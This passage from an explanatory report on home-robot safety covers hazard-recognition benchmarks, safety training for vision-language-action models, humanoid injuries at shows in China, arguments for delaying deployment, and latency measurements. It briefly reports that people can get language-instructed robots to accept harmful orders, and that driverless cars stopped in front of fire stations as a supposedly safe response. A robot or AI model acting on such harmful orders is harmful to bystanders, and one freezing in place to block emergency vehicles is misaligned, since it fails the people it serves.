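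A model might recognise that a cup at the table's edge could fall, yet still plan to wipe the table underneath it. Cui and colleagues argue that yes-or-no questions and rule-following tests cannot reveal this weakness, so their alternative requires the model to make a decision. It has 1,092 tasks that are each based on a single moment and 540 that unfold over time.

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) tests the VLA itself across 13 categories of safety. It adds up how much danger the robot causes and how long the danger lasts. This can distinguish a careful robot from one that was lucky, such as a robot that swings a knife past somebody's face but puts it in the drawer without hurting anyone.

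The reasoning model also has to give the VLA instructions that work. Utomo reports that ER 2 scored 60.0 percent when it directed a real VLA and 74.0 percent when a person drove the robot on its instructions. The person made up 14 points, but because even a capable human scored only 74 percent, many of the failures probably came from ER 2's instructions.

The gap between recognising a danger and physically dealing with it matters least when the robot only has to refuse. Declining to put bleach in the fridge takes no dexterity, but moving a cup away from the edge does, and a clumsy robot might knock it off. A robot that recognises a danger it can't handle well should usually leave the object alone and call somebody.

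One way to narrow the gap is to train caution into the VLA. *ShieldVLA* (2026) starts from the complaint that developers train VLAs purely to complete tasks. It uses an idea from control theory called reachability. Let *h* be a margin of safety that is positive while nothing is wrong, as in the barrier functions of the previous section. Then

*V* = the best that the robot can still do to keep the lowest future value of *h* as high as possible

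If *V* is positive, the robot can still avoid harm. A robot rushing a pan towards a wall may have a positive *h*, because it has not hit anything yet, and a negative *V*, because it can no longer stop in time. A second network learns to estimate *V* from experience. Where the estimate indicates safety, training rewards the VLA only for progress on the task. Near danger, training teaches it to recover instead. Older methods subtract a penalty for risk from the reward everywhere, so the robot always trades safety against success.

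The second network only estimates *V*, so it doesn't prove that the robot is safe. The experiments were also limited to driving small robots around, fetching objects and reaching across a table. To teach a VLA about bleach this way, somebody would have to define *h* for bleach near food, and then for thousands of other combinations. A model with general knowledge is attractive because nobody has to write those definitions.

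### Harmful orders and layers with holes

People can also get robots that take orders in ordinary language to accept harmful ones. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* acknowledges this weakness of the underlying models, and Google listed it among the risks of its 2025 on-board model. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, explains that the weakness is worse in a robot than in a chatbot because a bad instruction can pass from the planner to the motors. Supporters of semantic safety can answer that no wording of an order changes a current limit built into the hardware. Such a limit protects against blows and crushing, but not against an order to put something poisonous in a drink, which only the model could refuse.

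Google DeepMind responds to all these objections by arguing that no single safeguard has to be perfect. It compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. If a reasoning model misses 7 percent of dangers and a second safeguard misses 10 percent of what gets through, only 0.7 percent remain. This calculation holds only if the two fail for unrelated reasons. If both rely on the same camera and steam covers the lens, the second may miss everything the first missed.

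Several safeguards protect a child who walks up to the robot, including a laser scanner, a force limit and soft padding. When the robot puts bleach beside food, these physical safeguards have nothing to detect, so the robot's error rate is close to the model's. A model that catches nine dangerous placements in ten is much better than one that cannot recognise bleach, provided that the owner doesn't become less careful because of it. The second safeguard against this hazard has to be operational, such as a locked cupboard or a rule that the robot never handles cleaning products.

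## The case for waiting

Some specialists want a much broader restriction than a rule against robots handling cleaning products. They would keep general-purpose robots, especially full-size walking ones, away from the public until someone has shown that they are safe.

The best known of these specialists is Rodney Brooks, who helped create the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he advises people to stay at least 3 metres from any full-size walking robot. He predicts that nobody will certify humanoids for use around people until someone designs a much safer kind of walking robot.

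Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on driverless-car safety since the 1990s and published the book *Embodied AI Safety* in 2025. In *Just Turn Off All the Computers*, Embedded's interview with him about the book, he said that engineers may take risks if they reduce them properly. He is not asking for a ban, but he objects to what he calls the "Trust us, bro" approach, in which a company puts machines among the public now and promises they will save lives in ten years.

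### Why size matters

People walk on springy tendons that store energy in one step and return it in the next. According to Brooks, today's humanoids are stiff and balance by pumping energy into their legs whenever they start to tip. If a robot recovers, its legs push against the ground and lose the extra energy within a few hundred milliseconds. If it falls, its legs may have nothing to push against, so they swing fast and hit whatever is nearby.

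People have often felt safe standing beside a half-size humanoid, but Brooks warns them not to assume the same of a larger one. If every dimension of a robot grows by a factor *s*, its mass grows by *s*³, and so does the energy of a limb moving at a given speed. A robot one and a half times the size therefore has 3.4 times the energy, and one twice the size has 8 times. Brooks thinks the real increase could be greater, because a leg's strength grows only with its cross-section, or *s*², so a larger robot needs disproportionately thick legs. If the doubled robot falls, its centre of mass also starts twice as high, so the fall releases 16 times the energy.

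Makers do not have to scale a robot up in proportion, though. 1X has kept NEO to 30 kg, a third of the weight of the heavier humanoid in the earlier fall example. Brooks's argument is strong against heavy walkers but weaker against light ones. He also has a commercial interest, since he runs a company that makes wheeled robots.

Some people who build walking robots accept much of what Brooks says about the present. A commenter on his essay, who appears to work for Agility Robotics, agreed that the company's humanoid, Digit, should work in a separate cell for now. The commenter called 24 months a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely leave the cell at industrial sites, but did not extend that estimate to homes. Brooks, who was once too close to a Digit when it fell, was unconvinced.

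### Injuries so far

Most of the known injuries happened at shows in China. A video that spread in early June 2026 shows a Unitree G1 humanoid doing a spinning kick at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang and hitting a young boy in the stomach. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026) cites a Shanghai Daily report that the boy was not seriously hurt and that his mother thought the staff reacted slowly.

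Accounts differ on how the robot was controlled. Futurism's *Robot in Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Small Child* implies that somebody was operating it remotely. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, relays a report from the South Korean news agency Yonhap that the moves were programmed and the boy had leaned in close. Both could be true, because an operator can start a routine that the robot then performs without checking who is nearby. Neither account suggests that a learned model misjudged the boy, so the case is evidence about the robot's force and how close the audience stood.

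Lim puts the force of the G1's kick at about 100 newtons, well below the 280-newton limit for an adult's arm in the earlier example. If that is right, a limit measured on adults could allow a blow that leaves a small child doubled up in pain. But the number may be too low. Futurism says the G1's joints can produce more than 100 newton-metres of torque, and somebody may have mistaken that torque for a force.

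Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo* (2026) describes several other accidents. The table combines them with one from Futurism:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Harm reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before June | A G1 lost its balance at a show, fell and thrashed its limbs | A man's nose bled | Futurism |
| 21 March | A Unitree robot approached the audience swinging its arms and hit a boy in the face as it spun | Lim reports an injury but gives no details | Mint, Lim |
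| May | A robot fell at a sports day in Xinjiang as children ran onto the field, and kept kicking | None | Mint, NDTV |
| 22 October | Unitree's new H2-X lost part of a leg in a failed side flip in Hangzhou | None | Mint |

Mint places the March accident in Shaanxi province, while Lim places it in neighbouring Shanxi. There was also a fall during training in August. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a robot that hit a wall, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks.

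The nosebleed fits Brooks's warning about limbs that keep moving after a fall. It also shows that even a small humanoid can hurt someone, since the G1 weighs only about 32 kg. The reports don't describe a full-size walking robot injuring a bystander, perhaps because makers rarely let anyone near one.

Keeping the audience 3 metres away would probably have prevented the three injuries, and organisers know how to separate people from robots. In a 2026 half-marathon in Beijing, a humanoid finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, averaging about 7 metres per second. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, notes that it had its own lane and a support crew. Yet more than two months after a robot hit a child at the March show, another show let a child stand within reach of a kick. This supports Koopman's view that the public should not have to rely on an operator's good sense.

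These cases cannot show how often humanoids hurt people. Nobody has published how many hours the thousands of robots now in use have spent near the public, and the press mostly reports accidents that somebody filmed. The robots were also doing stunts, which is very different from carrying a cup across a living room.

### People who never agreed to the risk

In *Three Principles for Testing Safety Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, Millar and Heppner (2023) compare public robot trials with medical experiments. People near a robot under test are also test subjects, often without being told. They want developers to adopt three protections from medicine: informed consent, public reporting of harm, and rules for stopping a trial. Millar and Heppner do not ask every developer for lengthy testing before release, so their argument supports supervised trials more than a long wait.

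An adult can choose to live with a robot, as Emily Kate Genatowski, who researches domestic robots, has done. She discusses sharing her flat in Vienna with a G1 humanoid in The Recursive's *what really happens when you live with a humanoid robot*. A visitor who knows about the robot can decide not to come in. A three-year-old who lives with one can't make that choice or learn to stay 3 metres away from it, and most kitchens are too small for anyone to keep that distance.

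Parents can consent on a child's behalf, as they do for medical treatment. But a treatment is meant to help the child, whereas a robot that folds laundry mostly helps her parents. That makes it harder to justify exposing her to a risk that nobody has measured.

Koopman proposes holding the machine to the standard of a careful and competent person. Some driverless cars stopped in front of fire stations and blocked fire engines, and their makers defended stopping as the safe response to a fault. Koopman replies that a careful driver would usually have moved another 20 feet. A home robot that stopped in a doorway during a fire would not meet that standard either.

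He wants the maker to be liable for negligence whenever its machine falls below that standard. He argues that an injured person now usually has to prove a product defect, and that few lawyers will pay for such a case unless the loss runs into millions of dollars. A company that expects to pay for little of the harm it causes has less reason to wait.

Koopman also gives an example of why outsiders should check a design before the public encounters it. After riding in one company's driverless car, he learned that its emergency stop button only sent a signal to the computer that was driving, so the button might have done nothing if that computer had crashed. He has heard that the company has since fixed this. This is a single anecdote, but a test drive while the computer was working would not have revealed the fault. Koopman told a conference in June 2026 that many AI developers wrongly believe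 testing alone makes a product safe (James, 2026, *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety*).

*Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) calls on governments to require testing and certification. *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* (Ingold, 2026) calls for an assessment before sale, with the strictest requirements for humanoids that care for children or older people.

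### Whether one accident could set back the field

Waiting might also help robot makers. Koopman and Widen warn that the driverless car industry may lose the public's trust if it promises fewer deaths overall but neglects other kinds of harm. Similarly, if a heavy humanoid robot killed a child at home, people might also turn against light, wheeled robots that had harmed nobody.

The reaction to humanoid accidents has been mild so far. Many people joked about the kick in Xinjiang. After the H2-X lost part of its leg, some users of the Chinese social network Weibo called for sturdier designs, while others said such faults were natural in a developing technology. But none of these accidents caused a serious injury, so the response to them is weak evidence of how people would react to a death.

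### The reply from makers

Companies that want to start now argue that no laboratory can reproduce the variety of real homes. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) concedes that no training will cover every situation a robot may meet. By the companies' reasoning, a robot held back for five years would still meet surprises in its first week, and its maker would have learned little about homes in the meantime.

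Robots in homes could reveal problems much faster than robots in laboratories. Suppose a dangerous situation arises once in 10,000 hours of ordinary use. Ten laboratory robots working ten hours a day would take 100 days to cover that much time, and they would encounter only the situations their engineers had thought to set up. Robots in 200 homes, each working five hours a day, would take ten days.

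That is a good argument for trials in real homes but a weaker one for open sale, because 200 households of informed volunteers would be enough in this example. Ingold reports that Figure began testing its third humanoid in homes in late 2025, and 1X has started with its employees. Such trials can include a supervisor, exclude homes with small children at first, and stop after a serious accident. A company that sells 10,000 robots may learn faster, but it also exposes 10,000 households to any fault not yet found.

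Makers can also start with light robots and easy tasks. The NESS's *Is the Tech Really Ready For a Home Android* (2025) points out that a Roomba copes with a chaotic home because it does only one job. In Koetsier's interview *Robots won’t do chores, with OpenMind CEO Jan Liphardt*, Liphardt, whose company makes robot software, talks about teaching and home security as early uses. Brooks would have little reason to object in principle, since he has put robots into millions of homes himself.

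The limits have to cover what the robot handles as well as the robot's own weight. Longreads' *Kicking Robots* (2025) describes a hypothetical robot that is asked for tea and pours boiling water into a baby's cup. The limits also have to still apply after software updates, since a maker can give the same robot riskier tasks overnight.

Delay harms disabled and older people most. Someone who cannot bend down may wait hours for a carer to pick up a dropped phone. For that person, the fair comparison is between life with an imperfect robot and life without one. A disabled adult who lives alone can also accept the risk without imposing it on a child, so the objection about consent mostly does not apply.

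How much they lose by waiting depends on what the robots can do. Brooks expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away, largely because robots lack a good sense of touch. He describes an experiment in which a woman with numbed fingertips took four times as long as usual to pick up and light a match. If Brooks is right, they lose little by waiting for now. But he wrote before most of the models discussed here came out. In October 2026, Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, predicted a breakthrough within one to three years, though he sells humanoids and so has a reason to be optimistic.

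Some useful help needs little dexterity. Even the few simple jobs that 1X promises NEO will do from its first day could matter a great deal to somebody who has trouble walking. But a robot may badly hurt that person if it knocks them over, so a light wheeled robot would make a better first helper than a heavy legged one.

### What evidence could settle

Better evidence would resolve part of this dispute. Engineers can measure how hard a falling humanoid hits a person. Researchers can test whether trials in volunteers' homes reveal the same dangers as wider use, and whether a robot that fetches and carries helps a disabled person live independently.

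We cannot decide from evidence alone who should bear the remaining risk. Suppose that home robots prevented 100 serious injuries a year among older people but caused 10 among children. The total would fall by 90, and someone who cared only about the total would release the robots. Koopman and Widen reject that test for driverless cars, because the total can fall while risk shifts onto vulnerable people. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* makes the same objection, using the example of a sharp rise in deaths among schoolchildren. Koopman (2024) proposes that no group's risk should increase. Under that rule, the maker would have to find a way to prevent the 10 injuries to children before releasing the robots.

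## How much delay a task can bear

Supporters of on-board models and of server models both claim speed as an advantage, but these claims mean little until someone measures how much delay a robot can tolerate. Jiang and colleagues treat 10 runs a second as acceptable for a VLA, but they base that figure on camera rates, not on tests of whether robots succeed. Ordinary tests could not measure the tolerable delay either. *Reflex* (Chen, Zhang and Li, 2026) points out that most simulators freeze the scene while the model computes, so a model that takes ten seconds can score as well as one that takes ten milliseconds. Its own test keeps the scene moving during computation, in six tasks such as catching a ball and pushing a peg into a turning socket.

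The most thorough measurements so far come from VLALagBench, which Wen and colleagues published in November 2026. They took four simulated tasks that current VLAs nearly always complete when nothing moves, and then set the target in motion:

- **Release:** drop a package of cream cheese into a moving basket with an opening 12.2 cm wide.
- **Set-down:** place a bowl on a moving plate, within 3 cm of its centre.
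- **Grasping:** pick up a bowl that is riding on a moving cabinet.
- **Drawer:** pull open a drawer in a moving cabinet.

The targets travelled round closed paths at speeds from 0.001 to 0.2 metres per second. Wen and colleagues ran three VLAs (π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and another open model, MolmoAct2) and added delays of 0 to 250 milliseconds (ms). The robot carried out 20 actions a second, using five from each chunk. Each success rate comes from 200 attempts, so a rate near 50 percent could be off by about 7 points either way.

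When the target moved at 0.1 metres per second, a 100 ms delay cut π0.5's success rate at setting objects down from 71.5 to 40.5 percent, but at grasping only from 86.5 to 74.0 percent. When the target was almost still, even a 200 ms delay changed the success rate by just a few percentage points on any task. A robot clearing plates from a table can therefore wait for its model, but one putting a bowl on a tray that somebody is carrying can't wait long.

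### Acting on an old picture

A delay makes the robot act on older pictures. Observation staleness is the average age of the camera image behind the action that the robot is now carrying out. Suppose the robot takes a picture, computes a chunk with no delay, and executes five actions of 50 ms each. The first action relies on a fresh picture and the fifth on a picture four steps old, so the average age is two steps, or 100 ms. Any delay adds to the age of every action:

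average staleness = (*H* − 1) ÷ 2 + *L*

Here *H* is the execution horizon and *L* is the delay, both counted in steps. A delay of 200 ms is four steps, which raises the average to six steps, or 300 ms. In the extra 200 ms, a plate moving at 0.1 metres per second travels another 2 cm, which is two-thirds of the 3 cm tolerance, before counting any error by the robot itself. The basket allows much more error, because the package can land anywhere in its opening.

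### Stopping to think

Delay still causes problems in the basket task, but for a different reason. In synchronous execution, the robot carries out one chunk of actions, then holds its position until the next chunk arrives. With a 200 ms delay, these pauses slowed π0.5's average approach to the basket by 34 percent, and the arm fell behind. *RAPAC-DP* (2026) describes the same problem on a real arm picking a cube off a conveyor belt, where the cube kept moving during each pause and the arm could not track it.

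Asynchronous execution avoids the pauses by computing the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one, as EagleVLA does. Wen and colleagues tested two versions. A "lazy" robot requests a chunk as late as it can without running out of actions. A "continuous" robot sends a new request as soon as the previous chunk arrives.

Lazy execution removes the pauses but leaves the images just as old, so it separates the effects of these two causes of failure. With the basket moving at 0.1 metres per second and a delay of 200 ms, it raised π0.5's success rate from 48.5 to 81.5 percent and MolmoAct2's from 57 to 92 percent. Pauses had evidently caused most of the loss. GR00T N1.7 improved only from 30 to 32 percent, but it is a poor test of delay because its success rate was just 52 percent even with an almost still basket and no delay.

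Continuous execution also makes the pictures fresher, as long as the delay is short. The table applies Wen and colleagues' formulas to a robot that executes five actions per chunk in the first two modes:

| Delay | Average staleness, synchronous or lazy | Average staleness, continuous |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 150 ms | 50 ms |
| 100 ms | 200 ms | 125 ms |
| 200 ms | 300 ms | 275 ms |
| 250 ms | 350 ms | 350 ms |

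Continuous execution with a delay of 50 ms beat a robot that had no delay but used each picture for five actions. With the plate moving at 0.125 metres per second, the success rate at set-down was 70.0 percent, compared with 51.5 percent for the robot without delay. How often a robot takes a new picture can therefore matter more than how quickly its model responds. Taking pictures more often means more requests to the model, which add little load to a processor that serves one robot but a lot to one that serves many.

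Wen and colleagues found that a delay affects the robot much as a faster target would, and expressed this as a formula:

equivalent speed = actual speed × (1 + *a* × relative rise in staleness + *b* × pause steps per action)

They fitted *a* and *b* for each model and task. For π0.5 at set-down, *a* is 0.33 and *b* is 0.32. A synchronous robot with a 200 ms delay has a relative rise of 2 (from two steps to six) and pauses for four steps in every five actions. The bracket is then 1.92, so a plate moving at 0.1 metres per second is about as hard to hit as one moving at 0.19 with no delay. For the drawer, *a* is almost zero and *b* is 1.41, so nearly all the harm comes from pauses, and asynchronous execution removes it. At delays they had left out of the fitting, their predictions of π0.5's success were typically off by 5.7 points.

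A small trial on a real arm gave similar results. MolmoAct2 succeeded in every attempt with still objects, at delays of up to 467 ms. It grasped a small bag moving at only 0.02 metres per second in three of five attempts at 267 ms, and in none of five at 467 ms. When the arm had to drop the bag into a bowl moving at 0.05 metres per second, with a delay of 267 ms, synchronous execution succeeded in two of five attempts, lazy execution in four and continuous execution in all five. Five attempts are far too few to give reliable percentages, but the order of the results matches the simulations.

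All these targets were slow. The fastest moved at a fifth of a child's walking speed, and a walking child would move 30 cm in the time it takes a robot's information to become 300 ms old. The three VLAs in the main tests had also been trained on scenes with stationary targets, and π0.5 moved its hand at nearly the same speed however fast the target moved. Training on moving objects might make models more tolerant of delay, but DynamicVLA, which had such training, also succeeded less often when Wen and colleagues delayed it in a second simulator.

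### Joining one chunk to the next

Asynchronous execution creates a new problem when one chunk replaces another. Suppose the robot is carrying the pan across the kitchen and its current chunk takes it round the left side of a chair. The next chunk, computed from a newer picture, may take it round the right side. Either route works, but switching halfway makes the arm jerk, and averaging the two sends the pan into the chair.

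The best-known solution is real-time chunking, from Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*. It treats the new chunk like a picture with a missing part, which the model has to fill in so that it matches the part already there. Take a robot that carries out 50 actions a second, with 50 actions in each chunk, and suppose it has executed 25 of them:

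1. The program estimates how long the next computation will take, using the longest of its recent delays. If that is 120 ms, the robot will carry out six more actions before the answer arrives.
2. It fixes those six actions as the start of the new chunk, since nothing can change them any more.
3. In each pass of the model's refinement, the program pushes the first six actions strongly towards their fixed values.
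4. It pushes the next 19 actions towards the old plan as well, but less and less firmly, because the robot can still change them. The last 25 actions lie beyond the old chunk, and the model is free to choose them.
5. When the new chunk is ready, the robot switches to it at once and skips the six actions that it has already carried out.

The gradual weakening in the fourth step keeps the robot on the left of the chair unless the new picture shows a good reason to change. Fixing only the first six actions worked worse in simulation, particularly when the delay was short, because a few fixed actions gave the model too little to follow.

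Black, Galliker and Levine tested real-time chunking with π0.5 on six real tasks, including folding shirts, plugging in a network cable and lighting a candle with a match. The model ran on a server on the local network, and the team added 0, 100 or 200 ms to its normal delay. The 480 attempts took 28 hours of robot time. With real-time chunking, the robot worked just as fast with the extra delay as without it, whereas a synchronous robot slowed steadily as the delay grew. Two versions that averaged overlapping chunks shook the arms so badly at both 100 and 200 ms of added delay that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

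A shirt or a network cable doesn't move unless the robot moves it, so an old picture is still mostly correct. That is why these tasks tolerated more delay than those in VLALagBench, where 100 ms was enough to spoil many attempts. The problem these tasks posed was moving smoothly, and real-time chunking solved it, but it may not do so for every model. When Yang and colleagues, who developed EagleVLA, used real-time chunking with π0 on simulated tabletop tasks, its success fell as delay grew.

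A robot can also move smoothly but react slowly. According to Yang and colleagues, an asynchronous robot's reaction time lies between the delay and the delay plus the time it spends on each chunk. In the example above, the robot would take between 120 and 620 ms to react, depending on how long after the last picture the child walks in. *FASTER* (2026) criticises real-time methods for concentrating on smoothness and neglecting reaction. *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026) notes that an unbroken stream of actions does not guarantee success.

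### What later methods add

The pushing in the original method takes extra computation, which raised π0.5's computing time from 76 to 97 ms. Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, removed this extra computation by training the model with simulated delays, so that it learns to continue from a fixed set of opening actions. They tested the new version on π0.6, which built cardboard boxes and made espresso while running on a remote H100. The average delay was 108 ms, compared with 135 ms for the original method, and the robots worked about equally well with both. The new version drops the original's gentle push beyond the fixed actions, and *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) restores it.

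Other successors address the problem that the camera image is out of date by the time the robot acts on it. In an experiment in *FutureRTC* (2026), success stayed the same at every delay when the model received the image and joint positions from the moment its actions would begin. The loss therefore comes from outdated information, not from overlapping computation with movement. A real robot can't have that information in advance, so FutureRTC predicts it, which takes under 4 ms per run. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the model to cope with the mismatch between the image and the actions under way. Like EagleVLA's forecasts, both approaches can allow for the robot's own movements, and perhaps for a plate on a steady path, but not for a child who was out of sight when the image was taken.

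A robot could also look again sooner when it needs to. *ChunkTrust* (2026) lets the execution horizon vary, which raised the success of real-time chunking by 3.5 to 8.25 points across six combinations of setting and delay but required more computation. *React When You Need To* (2026) proposes that a robot move for long stretches while the scene stays the same and switch quickly to a new plan when it changes. This is closest to what a kitchen robot needs, but the robot must still notice the change, and it cannot react faster than its model computes.

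### Four places to run the same model

Wen and colleagues used their measurements to compare four ways of running π0.5. The task was set-down, with the plate moving at 0.075 metres per second, and each set-up used the execution mode and horizon that suited it best:

| Where the model runs | Total delay | Most requests per second | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Thor on the robot | 72.8 ms | No limit | 84.5% |
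| RTX 4090 nearby, over WiFi 7 | 37.8 ms | 20 | 95.0% |
| H100 over 5G | 42.9 ms | 5 | 82.0% |
| H100 in a distant data centre | 217.9 ms | No limit | 41.5% |

The nearby server performed best, and the distant one failed more often than it succeeded. The difference between the Jetson and the 5G server is small enough to be due to chance.

These results come from a simulation in which no signal crossed a real network. The team looked up computing times, added a fixed network delay of 5, 25 or 200 ms for the three servers, and ran the simulated robot with the total. The simulation rounds each delay up to a multiple of 50 ms, so the nearby server and the 5G server both count as 50 ms. The 13-point difference between their scores comes entirely from the limit of five requests a second, which represents a server that several robots share. With the H100 to itself and a perfectly steady 5G connection,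 the robot would have scored the same as with the nearby server.

The Jetson's time of 72.8 ms can also be reduced. It was measured with 16-bit numbers, and Xu and colleagues got the same model down to 44 ms on the same computer by using lower precision. That would also count as 50 ms, so if the lower precision did not make its movements worse, the on-board robot could match the nearby server, and only the distant data centre would be clearly behind.

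Sharing a processor can delay robots more than a short network connection does. In *Action Chunk Scheduling for Batched Robot Policy Serving*, Bansal, He and colleagues (2026) ran ten real arms from one data-centre processor, with a network round trip of only 5 to 10 ms. Nine arms sorted stationary bricks, and the tenth picked bricks off a turntable. When the arms took turns using the processor, the turntable arm had no action to carry out 43 percent of the time and picked two bricks a minute. When the server gave it priority, it had no action 13 percent of the time and picked more than eight bricks a minute. The figures are rough because the test consisted of three one-minute runs, but the effect is large.

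### Fast and local as separate demands

Speed and on-board computing are separate requirements, though people who want the model on the robot often treat them as one. VLALagBench supports the need for speed when targets move, especially when the robot has to be precise. It gives little support for requiring speed in general, since much housework involves objects that stay still. With still targets and a delay of 250 ms, the old method of stopping to wait was the safest choice. It kept π0.5's success at set-down at 94.5 percent, while both asynchronous modes fell to about 82 percent because they used the later, less reliable actions of each chunk.

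A server in the same building did best, so the case for "local" models depends on whether the word includes such a server. The measurements are evidence against distant data centres and crowded servers, but not against servers in general. Even a server in the same building would not replace a separate system that stops the robot when the child comes near.

Parts of a model can also differ in how much delay they tolerate. Peng and colleagues ran one network remotely and a small one near the robot. Success stayed high when the remote network's image information was up to 40 steps old, twice the greatest age in training, because the small network still received a current image. Most of their evidence comes from simulation, with only a small pilot on a real robot.

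### Rare long delays

VLALagBench gives every answer the same delay, but delays in real systems vary. Suppose a server answers in 40 ms, except that one answer in 1,000 takes one second. The average delay is only 41 ms, but a robot that sends 20 requests a second will meet a one-second delay about 70 times an hour. If a child walks in at a random moment, there is roughly a 2 percent chance that the robot is waiting for one of these slow answers and the model has no new picture.

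The strongest evidence that such delays are harmless comes from a simulation by Bansal and colleagues. When they kept the typical network delay at 50 ms in each direction but made it vary more, the robots' output barely changed. When they raised the typical delay, output fell steadily. The typical delay therefore matters more than its variation to a warehouse manager who counts finished tasks. But the simulated objects did not move by themselves, and a late answer wasted only a little time. The team also measured average output across a fleet, which a single accident would barely change.

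The robots coped with delays because they had stored actions to carry out while they waited, but this protects them only until the stored actions run out. A robot with 0.2 seconds of stored movement can get through ten separate delays of 100 ms without pausing, but a single one-second delay, the same total, leaves it without instructions for 0.8 seconds. A larger store would keep it moving, but without using its cameras. *Speculative Policy Orchestration* (2026) describes this weakness, and its design keeps a simple safety check on a computer near the robot.

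Real-time chunking has a similar limit. At 50 actions a second, a one-second delay lasts for an entire chunk of 50 actions, leaving none to join to the new chunk. The version that learns from simulated delays was trained on delays of up to 200 ms, so a longer delay would fall outside its training.

Control engineers have long known that the pattern of late answers matters. *Real-Time scheduling* (2015), a text on computers that must meet deadlines, explains that a controller can often miss a deadline without serious harm but may lose control if it misses too many, or too many in a row. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) gives a way to work out which patterns of missed deadlines a given system can tolerate.

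Balance makes a good example. Treat a humanoid as a stiff pole with its mass at height *h*, starting at rest with a slight lean. If nothing corrects it, then for small angles

lean after *t* seconds = starting lean × cosh(*t* × √(9.81 ÷ *h*))

The function cosh barely rises at first and then grows exponentially. With the mass 0.9 metres up and a starting lean of 1 degree, the lean grows by less than a tenth of a degree in 0.1 seconds, but reaches almost 14 degrees after a full second. The robot can therefore tolerate ten gaps of 0.1 seconds if it corrects its lean after each one, while a single one-second gap could make it fall.

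Moving the VLA on board removes long delays caused by the network, but others can remain. *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) lists graphics processor scheduling and command queues as further causes of varying delay. Short tests are unlikely to reveal the worst cases. If one run in 1,000 is very slow, a test of 300 runs has a 74 percent chance of including no slow runs. But the maker can control everything that runs on an on-board computer and test the finished product for millions of runs, which it cannot do for the WiFi in a customer's flat.

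A robot that relies on a server needs an on-board fallback, and its maker can set a deadline for the fallback to take over. For example, if no response has arrived within 200 ms, the fallback could begin to slow the arm gently, instead of letting the stored actions run out and the arm stop abruptly. The deadline must leave enough stored movement for the gentle stop, so it should depend on the longest delay the robot can tolerate with the load it is carrying.

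## How often learned robots fail in unfamiliar places

To measure the effect of delay alone, Wen and colleagues needed tasks that VLAs almost always complete when nothing moves, and such tasks were hard to find. π0.5 averages a success rate of 16.9 percent on RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, and 28.0 percent on RoboLab, which simulates a wider range of household tasks. Wen and colleagues chose LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which π0.5, MolmoAct2 and GR00T N1.7 all succeed about 97 percent of the time.

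Even those scores depended on where things stood. Wen and colleagues gave the target of each task a range of new starting positions, let it creep along at one millimetre per second, and added no delay:

| Task | π0.5 | MolmoAct2 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a package into a basket | 93.0% | 83.0% | 52.0% |
| Place a bowl on a plate | 93.5% | 74.0% | 56.0% |
| Pick up a bowl | 98.5% | 99.5% | 98.0% |
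| Pull open a drawer | 94.5% | 81.0% | 69.5% |

This is about the mildest change a robot could meet in a home, because the objects and instructions stayed the same. Yet on two of the tasks, GR00T N1.7 went from near-perfect to failing almost half its attempts. It had probably learned to rely partly on where the basket and the plate usually stand, which doesn't work when they are moved.

### Three homes absent from the training data

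Physical Intelligence ran an early and much-cited test of a VLA in real homes. *π0.5* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, describes training it on about 400 hours of recordings from wheeled, two-armed robots in about 100 homes, along with recordings from other robots and material from the web. The company then tested its robots in three homes that were not in the training data. The robots tried to put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten attempts at each task.

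The robots did consistently well. Many of these jobs took two to five minutes and several steps, and earlier VLAs had not been shown to do anything comparable in places they had not been trained on. But the score was the share of steps completed, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink earned about 50 percent. Ten attempts are also too few to detect occasional failures reliably, since a robot that fails 10 percent of the time has about a one in three chance of completing all ten.

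The robot had trouble with some drawers because their handles were unlike any in the training data, and some cabinets were physically hard for it to open. When it wiped up a spill, its arm could hide the spill from its cameras. It sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away.

### Tests by outsiders

Physical Intelligence chose its own tasks, as makers generally do. *RoboArena* (2025) introduced an independent alternative, which seven academic institutions ran on one type of robot arm. Each evaluator picked a task and a place, ran two anonymous models one after the other in the same scene, and recorded which did better. More than 600 of these comparisons produced a ranking of seven models, but the ranking does not show how often even the best model fails.

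Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same approach on a larger scale in *RoboColosseum* and published success rates. In September and October 2026 they ran 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices, parks, food courts and factories. They tested five VLAs, among them π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and MolmoAct2, and three general-purpose AI models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Evaluators made up tasks they thought feasible with whatever was at hand, and no model was trained for the specific tasks.

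No model succeeded in more than 13 percent of attempts in any of six task categories, including picking and placing, opening and closing, and handling cloth. Success averaged 30.7 percent on tasks that people rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4 percent on tasks rated 9 or 10.

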